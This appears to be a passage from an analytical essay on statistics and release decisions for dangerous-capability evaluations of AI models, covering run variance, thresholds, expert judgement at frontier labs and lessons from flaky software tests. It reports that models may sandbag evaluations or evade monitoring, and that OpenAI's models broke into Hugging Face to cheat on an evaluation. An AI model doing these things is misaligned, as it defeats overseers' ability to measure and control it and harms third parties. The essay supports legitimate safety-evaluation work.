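The bounds above assume that the runs are independent. Separate attempts at a single task, such as the backup server, may be nearly independent. The assumption fails when a developer repeats a few tasks many times and then draws a conclusion about a whole field.

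Suppose the developer gives a model ten hacking tasks, runs each thirty times, and sees no success in 300 runs. The developer has good evidence that the model can rarely, if ever, do those ten tasks, but has only ten independent observations about hacking tasks in general. A model that always solves a quarter of such tasks and never solves the rest would fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The formula for ten clean runs, applied to the ten tasks, shows that the model could solve up to 26 per cent of all such tasks. Running each task three thousand times would not lower that limit.

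The same problem appears in the uncertainty of an average score. If there are N tasks with R runs each, then

variance of the mean score = (B + W/R) / N

B is the variance between tasks, or how much the true success rate differs from one task to another. W is the variance within tasks, the average of p(1 − p), which arises because the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls B the data variance and W the prediction variance. More runs per task reduce only the W term, while more tasks reduce both.

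*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates the difference with simulated data from 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. The mean score was 48 per cent, and the correct standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. The paper's figures imply that unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would have reduced the correct standard error only to about 7.1 points.

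Measurements on real models show the same pattern. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems under each of two prompts. On average, a model's five runs all succeeded or all failed on about 80 per cent of the problems. For a typical model, the 495 runs under one prompt gave about as much information about performance on new problems as 124 independent runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and 23 per cent at most.

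These were ordinary coding problems at a setting that makes the model's output less random than usual, and the share of run-to-run variation would be larger on tasks that a model solves about half the time. A study of average scores also leaves out the use of repeated runs to find rare successes. A dangerous-capability evaluation may need to find a task that the model solves in one run out of fifty, and five runs will usually miss it. A developer with a limited budget must therefore choose between covering more tasks and running each task more times. Covering more tasks is better for a claim about a whole field, while more runs per task are better for a claim about a specific attack.

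Readers cannot always tell from published results which kind of claim the numbers support. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that drew harmful responses, from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, but cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

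### Testing several capabilities

A developer normally tests for several dangers, and each extra test adds another chance of error. Whether this calls for a correction depends on how the developer uses the results.

If an evaluator makes a separate claim for each capability that the success rate is below the limit, it needs to correct for the number of tests. Suppose it tests ten capabilities, each at 95 per cent confidence. If all ten true rates were exactly at the limit and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5 per cent for each. With a 1 per cent limit, this raises the number of clean runs needed for each capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and an alternative based on the work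 of R. J. Simes.

A rule that releases the model only if every test shows a rate below its limit needs no correction for multiple testing. For example, a model that is over the limit only for virology would be released by mistake only if it passed the virology test, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The nine other tests can only reduce its chance of release.

Corrections can also increase the wrong kind of error. *AgentAssay* recommends one for sets of tests that check whether an updated agent has got worse. The default in those tests is that the agent has not got worse, so the correction makes it harder to fail a good agent by accident. If a release gate treated models as safe by default, the same correction would make it more likely to pass a dangerous model.

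The drawback of requiring a model to pass every test is that safe models fail more often. If a safe model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35 per cent of the time. The developer can improve those odds by making more runs in each test, but this again costs money.

### Cost, elicitation and the choice of tasks

A large AI company can afford the runs needed for some evaluations. AISI reports that each run of its simulated company network costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, the 299 runs needed for a 1 per cent limit would cost about $25,000, and the 2,995 needed for a 0.1 per cent limit about $255,000. But Pilditch notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks already use hundreds of dollars' worth of text processing. Hundreds of repetitions are not feasible when each one requires a novice to spend weeks in a laboratory.

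If an attacker can retry, the developer needs more runs, because the limit on the success rate per run has to be much lower. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5 per cent, the developer needs about 58 clean runs for every attempt the attacker could make, or 1,169 runs for twenty attempts. A developer can do enough runs if the attacker is a lone criminal with a small budget, but probably not if the attacker is a state.

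Sequential testing reduces the amount of testing needed, and better testers may reduce it further. Kaur compares passive prompts with a campaign in which experts adapt their approach as they go. If such a campaign would draw out the harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of risky models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one campaign that finds no such behaviour multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence. Kaur chose these figures for illustration, and real campaigns may distinguish risky models from acceptable ones less well. An entire campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert tried a hundred prompts, because each prompt depended on the answers to earlier ones.

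Weak elicitation is a more serious objection, because no number of runs can overcome it. If the tester gave the model poor tools, 299 runs without a success show only that the model rarely succeeds with poor tools. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, and that nobody can be certain how far beyond those bounds protective measures need to reach. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation in almost the opposite way, as a procedure that gives an upper limit on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. The two positions are compatible, because Redwood's procedure requires the tester to draw out the model's best performance on a substitute task and then extrapolate from that task to real use. A confidence bound accounts for chance variation between runs, but not for errors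 in either of those steps.

One reply is to test the elicitation methods as well as the model. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means trying the methods on a reference model known to have the capability. If they reliably bring out the capability in that model, their failure to do so in the new model is some evidence that the new model lacks it. Without this check, nobody can tell how strong that evidence is. The check is less reassuring if the new model recognises tests and underperforms on purpose, since the reference model may not do that.

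Another reply is to demand a wide margin. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* (2024) that developers who rely on a model's inability to cause harm must leave room for improvements made after release, such as better scaffolding. They could test easier tasks than the harm would require, or choose a lower limit. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows from 5 to 71 per cent, so a margin of two or three times looks too small. To set the margin, developers have to guess how much future tools will improve the model's performance, and the statistics do not help with that guess.

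The tasks may also be a poor sample of what an attacker would do. The usual formulas treat tasks as random draws from a larger population, but evaluators pick them by hand, and Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. For some dangers, a representative test is impossible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Evaluators can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, but passing that test is very different from building a weapon.

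Testers can partly make up for this by searching for the tasks on which a model is most dangerous. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues show that passing such a search supports a general conclusion only if the search would eventually have found any problem that existed. A more practical defence is to choose tasks that an attacker could not avoid. If every route to a harmful outcome requires a certain step, and the model does not help an attacker complete that step, it does not matter that the step is unrepresentative of the whole. It is hard to know that no other route exists, so the developer has to rely on people who understand the attack.

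## The view that experts should judge all the evidence, with caution where doubt remains

The large AI companies leave release decisions to people who weigh test results alongside other evidence. After two successes in ten runs on the backup server, these people would want to know whether the successes were genuine, how the model did on related tasks, what professional hackers achieved with it, and how much an attacker could improve its performance with better tools. If they still could not tell whether the model had reached the capability threshold, they would treat it as if it had.

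The companies' main argument is that no score measures danger in the real world. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI tests whether the model can correct faulty laboratory procedures, because it suspects that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind its release decisions, describes such tests as proxies. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by using the test results together with its "holistic judgment" of everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were.

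On this view, experts should consider variation between runs when they judge the quality of the evidence. Variation does not automatically block a release, but the developer still has to take the result into account.

### How the companies decide

Every model covered by OpenAI's framework goes through automated evaluations before deployment. For each evaluation, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. If all the scores are below their indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model but does not have to. The group sends its recommendation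 to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI handles uncertain results mostly by assuming that they understate the danger. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since others may later find better ways to draw them out. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI's framework suggests working around this or using a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The company also starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision that it has.

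Google DeepMind also relies on expert assessment once a model crosses an alert threshold, and takes precautions when it cannot rule out that the model has reached the capability threshold. Its approach differs from OpenAI's mainly in what the experts must judge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's cyber threshold concerns the harm that would follow, whereas OpenAI's thresholds concern what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold, even if both companies agreed about every test result.

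Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves more to judgment. An earlier version named cyberattack as a possible serious risk but set no exact threshold. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category without settling the matter, according to Anterola and colleagues, although the company still tests for the ability. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic weighs scores together with other evidence. Its threshold for AI research applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a specified acceleration of progress, according to a company filing quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic itself decides whether that threshold has been crossed, and a forecast can be enough.

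### Treating a possible danger as a real one

In its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI built caution into both the scoring and the verdict. It ran four tests for the High threshold and compared the model's scores with those of human experts.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
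| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the threshold is 48 correct answers. Astra's score amounts to 38. It refused another 16 questions or answered them incompletely, and OpenAI counted all 16 as correct, for a total of 54. This is pessimistic, because the model would probably have got some of them wrong. Three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High. It added that two of the three tests might have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

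The argument for this kind of caution comes from comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the experts' probability that the model is above the capability threshold. If the developer releases it, the expected loss is qL, where L is the loss from a false clearance. If the developer holds it back, the expected loss is (1 − q)D, where D is the loss from a false alarm. Holding it back is the better choice when

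qL > (1 − q)D

which rearranges to

q > D / (L + D)

If releasing a dangerous model were only as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold the model back only when it was more likely than not to be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad, the cut-off falls to a 10 per cent chance of danger, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, experts need to be 99 per cent sure that the model is below the danger threshold before the developer releases it, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by ruling something out.

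The experts also need a way to get from test results to q. Suppose that, before the server test, they see a 5 per cent chance that the model is above the threshold. They would expect a model above it to succeed in 20 per cent of runs and a model below it in 2 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives these values:

| Successes in ten runs | Probability that the model is above the threshold |
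|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 51% |

With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the developer would release the model after ten clean runs and hold it back after a single success. But if the experts had started with an estimate of 10 per cent, ten clean runs would lower it only to 1.4 per cent, and they would hold the model back even though nobody had seen it succeed. That is reasonable if the starting estimate reflects real knowledge, such as how close the previous model came. But an outsider cannot check whether it does unless the company wrote the estimate down.

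L and D are also hard to estimate. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose such a disaster would cause $200 billion in damage and an unnecessary delay would cost $2 billion. If every false clearance led to a disaster, the cut-off would be about 1 per cent. If only one in ten did, L would be $20 billion and the cut-off about 9 per cent. Two people who interpret the test results the same way could therefore disagree about whether to release the model.

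The cost rule helps to explain why companies apply the cautious default so readily at the lower thresholds. A model at OpenAI's High level needs extra safeguards, but the company can still release it. The only harms from a false alarm are then the expense of the safeguards and the annoyance of legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses. This makes D smaller, which lowers the cut-off. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its own research, where interrupting an experiment does little harm compared with letting a model break out of its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is a false positive. Otherwise the company expects them to pause the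 activity.

### Safety margins and the case for another test

A developer that waits for a test to show that a model has reached the capability threshold will probably find out late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing as a search for the highest level of danger that a model can be seen to reach. The estimate can fall short of the true level but never exceed it, since they assume that a model fails every test above its real ability. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they detect nothing in the top stretch of the model's ability is

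e^(−km)

where m is the length of that stretch and k is the sensitivity of the tests. For a model that has only just passed the capability threshold, m is close to zero, so the tests will almost certainly miss it.

An alert threshold makes up for this delay. If the developer places it a distance m below the capability threshold, the chance that a model reaches the capability threshold without having set off the alert is e^(−km). To keep that chance to 5 per cent, m has to be about 3/k. For example, if the tests lag behind the model's true ability by two months' worth of progress on average, the alert threshold has to be six months' worth of progress below the capability threshold. If progress doubled in speed, the alert would be just as likely to go off in time, but the developer would have half as long to prepare.

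In practice nobody knows k, and Bova and colleagues expect it will usually be hard to measure. A company can still account for factors that would require a wider margin, such as weak tests, fast progress, long gaps between rounds of testing, and tools that might improve the model after release.

After an alert, the usual next step is more testing. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a harder set of challenges, and OpenAI has its deep dives. The cost rule can be extended to show when this is worthwhile. Suppose that another test would settle the question at a cost of C, including the delay. Testing is better than immediate release if C is less than qL, and better than holding the model back if C is less than (1 − q)D. The experts should therefore order the test whenever q lies between

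C/L and 1 − C/D

If L is 99 times D, and the test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, this middle zone runs from 0.1 to 90 per cent. The zone is narrower for real tests, which rarely settle the question. Even so, two successes in ten runs would normally fall inside it, and a developer could justify releasing or shelving the model without another test only if that test were unusually expensive.

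### ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI began to prepare for them to reach it. In July it classified ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Fourteen months later, its verdict on Astra was still precautionary. The cautious default can therefore last for several generations of models if nobody finds a test that resolves the doubt.

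In cybersecurity, OpenAI adopted the default before it had a model that called for it. Its models' success rate on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later. MENA TECH reported that the company therefore said it was preparing as if every new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

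Astra was a harder case because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations and advice from experts. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies on further tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

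These measures used a lot of computing power and delayed training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covered. The company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, not only because of the doubt about Astra.

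By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During the test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In separate expert-led work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found a way to run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page, and a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

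The experts reached this conclusion by inferring a wide ability from a few impressive demonstrations, not from a stated success rate. The published evidence also doesn't match the threshold exactly, since one version of the threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems and the examples concern a browser and an operating system. A stricter reader of the threshold could have asked for more proof and left Astra at High in the meantime, so expert judgement produced the more cautious result in this case.

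OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. By then the question had changed from what the model could do to whether its safeguards would hold. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. For this reason, OpenAI also uses other protections, including classifiers that check for misuse and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. But experts judging the safeguards still face much the same problem as when they judge the model's capabilities, because results vary from one attempt to the next.

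The finding that Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology had weaker support. The model scored below the indicative threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests. On one, which involved predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. The other three tests were new, and OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set their thresholds, which it called preliminary and difficult to choose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The company had no sign that the model did this in the biology tests, but that ability makes any low score a little less reassuring.

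Later decisions followed a similar pattern. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Such results leave experts with little doubt about capability, and the release decision depended on who would get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two weeks later, describes a safety review at each stage from research to internal use to public release. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

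### Whether judgement lets the thresholds move

Leaving the decision to experts is risky because they may see the results, want to release the model, and then decide that the threshold was higher than everyone had thought. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because each new model is only slightly better than the last, and the experts can always find a reason why a slightly higher score is still below the threshold.

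*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure but criticizes the sections on safeguards for saying almost nothing about how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". In terms of the cost rule, OpenAI has promised to act when the risk is too high but has not said what value of q would be too high.

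Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in his review of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. He writes that the company collects a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes". He thinks this usually produces good decisions. In biology, for instance, he agrees that the model did not reach the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds. Graders estimated that teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic never said what result would have crossed the threshold, so nobody can tell whether the next improvement will cross it.

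Mowshowitz disagrees outright with Anthropic about AI research. Anthropic stated that using Mythos 5.2 did not double its rate of progress, the level set by the threshold. Mowshowitz cites an estimate for another of Anthropic's internal models, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. It put the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits of the statistical model gave 2 or more. If the same figures held for Mythos 5.2, and the 32 fits amounted to a 32 per cent chance that it was over the threshold, the cost rule would justify clearing it only if a false clearance were at most about 2.1 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is a strangely low ratio for a threshold meant to guard against catastrophe. The share of fits is not exactly a probability, the other model may have been more capable, and Anthropic's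 system card listed limitations, though Mowshowitz considered them easy to overcome. But with such an estimate for a similar model, Anthropic could hardly rule out the capability.

The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had determined the threshold was met. It explained that it had relied on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. This answers part of the criticism, because the policy covers expected progress and Anthropic applied it. But it does not explain how Anthropic could clear the current model when the interval for a similar one extended well above 2. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, which is a good argument for a wider margin.

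OpenAI can point out that it sets indicative thresholds before testing and publishes its reasons for each major release. It has said that it expects to change its newest biology tests and their thresholds as it learns more. There is also a good reason not to let the scores decide automatically. Astra refused more questions than earlier models on some of the biology tests, and some of Astra's adjusted scores jumped because OpenAI counts refusals as successes. The company attributes most of the jump to safety training. Under a fixed rule, these refusals would have counted as evidence of greater danger, so someone had to recognise why the scores had risen.

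That is a strong argument for keeping experts in charge of interpretation, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the standard after the tests. Before testing a model, a company could write down which combination of results would change its release decision, and still let its experts depart from this if they explained why. Outsiders would then at least see when a threshold had changed.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less when an attacker can use another company's model. But if several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its requirements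 in response to the others.

### Thresholds based on expected harm

Common thresholds would reduce that pressure. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to derive them, with a minimum standard that every company would share and outsiders could audit. Companies could still set stricter limits for themselves. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the proposal starts from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

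expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. The harm attributable to AI is the total with the model minus the total without it, added up over all the kinds of attack. The result is then multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1, access for approved users as less than 1, and published weights can count as more.

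In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 per cent, expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If only vetted customers could use the model, and the release factor were 0.1, the added harm would be $20 million. A regulator with a limit of $50 million on added harm would allow the restricted release and forbid the public one.

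This method has advantages over a threshold such as "severe scale". It makes a company state its assumptions, shows how restricted access can make a dangerous model acceptable, and allows comparisons between policies written in different terms. Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's High level and Google's threshold describe roughly the same cyber harm and could share a minimum standard. They see no way to harmonise OpenAI's Critical level yet, because it has no equivalent at the other two companies.

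The figures needed for a real calculation are very uncertain. The proposal uses $500 billion as the yearly global cost of cybercrime, an estimate with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 0.2 per cent increase would be $1 billion on the central estimate, but anything from $200 million to $2 billion across the interval. California's law on advanced AI also uses a figure of $1 billion, but for damage from a single incident, which the researchers acknowledge does not correspond to a yearly total. The proposal's attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, and they do not intend the calculation to decide releases.

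For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number, so the method is useful only for identifying what is missing. For AI research, they set expected harm aside and suggest measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. They consider this standard workable already because it covers the language all three companies use. The dispute over Mythos 5.2 suggests the standard would still need a rule for estimates whose uncertainty range includes the threshold.

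A variable test result makes the calculation harder. The proposal uses AISI's simulated company network as its best public evidence of how well models carry out long attacks, but warns that success there is not the same as success against real companies. Suppose a developer nonetheless took P directly from the server test. Two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 2.5 to 55.6 per cent, so the highest estimate of harm would be 22 times the lowest. More runs would narrow that range, but somebody would still have to judge how far a success rate on a practice network applies to a real one.

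## The view that an unreliable evaluation should be set aside until it is repaired

On this view, a developer that finds an evaluation unreliable should stop using it to decide on release until someone has repaired it. The views described so far assume that the ten runs on the backup server measured the model, but the results may partly reflect faults in the test, such as a script that scores runs wrongly or a tool that crashes.

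Suppose the scoring script also reports a success in 20 per cent of the runs in which the model fails, because it mistakes a restart of the server for a takeover. In the earlier example, experts who saw a 5 per cent chance that the model was above the capability threshold raised their estimate to 51 per cent after two successes in ten runs. With the faulty script, ten runs would produce an average of 3.6 reported successes for a model above the threshold and 2.2 for a model below it. Two reported successes are then slight evidence that the model is below the threshold, and Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 3 per cent. Experts who did not know about the fault would still raise their estimate to 51 per cent.

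A fault in an evaluation can also hide a dangerous capability. If a broken tool ruins four runs in five, a model that would otherwise succeed in 20 per cent of runs succeeds in only 4 per cent. Its chance of failing ten runs in a row is then 66 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if the tool works. People who care only about safety therefore have their own reason to exclude faulty tests from release decisions.

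False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Micco (2016) reports in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that Google's engineers commonly ignored genuine failures in software tests with a record of false ones. He compares this to airline pilots ignoring an alarm on the Boeing 737. A safety committee that has investigated five false alarms from the same hacking test may investigate the sixth alarm less carefully.

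These are good arguments for not trusting a faulty evaluation, but they do not show that the model is safe to release. If the developer discards the server test, the experts return to their starting estimate of 5 per cent. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, they would have to hold the model back until they had a repaired test or other evidence. The developer must also discard the faulty test's clean results, since the same faults could have produced them.

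### Voiding a run, making an evaluation advisory, and retiring it

A developer can void a single run, make an evaluation advisory so that it no longer blocks release, or retire the evaluation. People often confuse these options, but a reason that justifies voiding a run may not justify retiring the evaluation.

To void a run, the developer needs evidence of a specific fault in that run, such as a log showing that the network went down, and the fault should be one that would have voided the run whatever its result. Voiding runs does not always help the developer. If a tool crashed in three of the eight unsuccessful runs on the backup server, voiding those three leaves two successes in seven valid runs and raises the observed success rate from 20 to 29 per cent.

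Another reason to void a run is cheating, the subject of AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. But the cheating can itself be an adverse result. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, which made their scores on the intended tasks worthless but was also a real attack on a company.

If an evaluation is advisory, the developer keeps running it and experts keep reading the results, but a model's success on it no longer stops the release. This makes sense if known faults cause too many false alarms for the evaluation to block releases, but the successes are still worth investigating. The developer also needs another working evaluation of the same danger, because otherwise no test for that danger can stop a release. It should set a date for the repair, since there is less pressure to fix a test that no longer delays releases.

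Retiring an evaluation makes sense when its faults are too widespread to repair, or when models have seen the answers in training. An evaluation can sometimes be repaired even after models have reached very high scores on it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* describes problems in CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific code. These problems would have been hard to anticipate with less capable agents. The researchers released an improved version, CORE-Bench v1.1.

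Variation between runs is a good reason to look for a fault in the test, but it does not justify any of these steps until someone finds one. A sound test will give varying results if the model can do the task only some of the time.

### Flaky tests in software

Software engineers have long had a similar problem with "flaky" tests, which both pass and fail on the same code. A failed software test is a warning that a change may have broken something.

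Micco found that about 1.5 per cent of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and that almost 16 per cent of tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84 per cent of the time. Google required every test to pass before a release, but an average project had about 1,000 tests, so around 15 could be expected to fail because of flakiness. Engineers fixed flaky tests about as fast as new ones appeared.

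Google therefore let engineers re-run failed tests, or mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Another tool automatically quarantined the flakiest tests, stopping them from blocking changes and filing a request for repair. Micco warned that quarantine could easily hide a real bug, such as a race condition, which appears only when two processes run in a particular order. Google made the same point in a later post, which counted about 63,000 flaky tests among 4.2 million in a week. If the product behaves unpredictably, ignoring the test means ignoring a bug.

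In the comments on his post (Google, 2016), Micco told a reader that Google kept no accurate count of the real bugs behind flaky tests. Another commenter described a system much like advisory status. That commenter's company tried to run each test hundreds of times and pressed its teams to move inconsistent tests to a separate suite, which was still used to find bugs but did not block changes. The commenter thought that complex tests of a whole system would always be flaky, and that those that never flaked rarely found bugs.

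If that is also true of AI evaluations, a rule against variable tests would remove some of the most useful ones. A simulated attack with 32 steps can go wrong at many more points than a multiple-choice quiz, but it is also much closer to the harm the developer is worried about.

### Real faults that look like flakiness

The best evidence on what engineers could lose by dismissing flaky tests comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) uses results from 10,000 consecutive builds (versions of the software assembled for testing) over nine months. When a Chromium test fails, the system re-runs it up to five times. If the test passes on any re-run, the system labels it flaky and lets the build continue; otherwise, it treats the failure as a real fault.

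The researchers used a common type of tool that predicts whether a test is flaky from the words in its code. They trained it on the first 8,000 builds and tried it on the failures in the other 2,000. When the tool labelled a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2 per cent of the time. But it also gave that label to 1,768 of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults (76.2 per cent). Chromium's developers did not dismiss these failures, but they would have if they had followed the tool.

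The tool could be so accurate and still miss so many real failures because flaky failures outnumbered real ones by 94 to one. Someone who called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9 per cent of the time. A developer who says nearly all of an evaluation's past alarms were false could be making the same mistake, since that record may be a poor guide to whether the latest alarm is real.

Even if Chromium had had a perfect list of flaky tests, ignoring those tests would have hidden real faults. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a real fault, 38.3 per cent had been flaky in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a real fault (73 per cent), every test that caught the fault had been flaky at another time, so Chromium would have had no warning if it had ignored all such tests.

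Haben and colleagues therefore recommend judging each failure instead of the test's reputation. When they trained a tool to do this, it mislabelled only 20.3 per cent of the real faults. But it also raised more false alarms, so developers would have had to investigate nearly 19,000 flaky failures, up from 2,435. Adding information about how long tests ran and how often they had flaked before reduced the false alarms, but the share of missed faults rose to 42.3 per cent. A company can be more thorough with a dangerous-capability evaluation, because reading the transcripts of two successful runs takes far less work than investigating thousands of software failures.

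### Where the comparison with software fails

Most programs should give the same result every time, so engineers who see a software test both pass and fail on the same code have reason to suspect the test or the computer it runs on. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model's occasional success may be the danger the developer is looking for.

Google's rule of three in a row is sensible for software but can work badly for dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose the developer counted a takeover of the backup server only if the model managed it three times running. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of runs would meet that standard in only 0.8 per cent of three-run trials (pass^3). But an attacker needs only one success, and with three attempts would get in at least once 49 per cent of the time (pass@3).

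The Chromium figures also leave out this kind of danger. Haben and colleagues counted a fault as real only if the test failed on every re-run, so a real bug that appeared one time in five would almost always have gone into the flaky group. Their study shows how easily people could dismiss consistent faults as flakiness, and the risk is presumably greater for intermittent ones.

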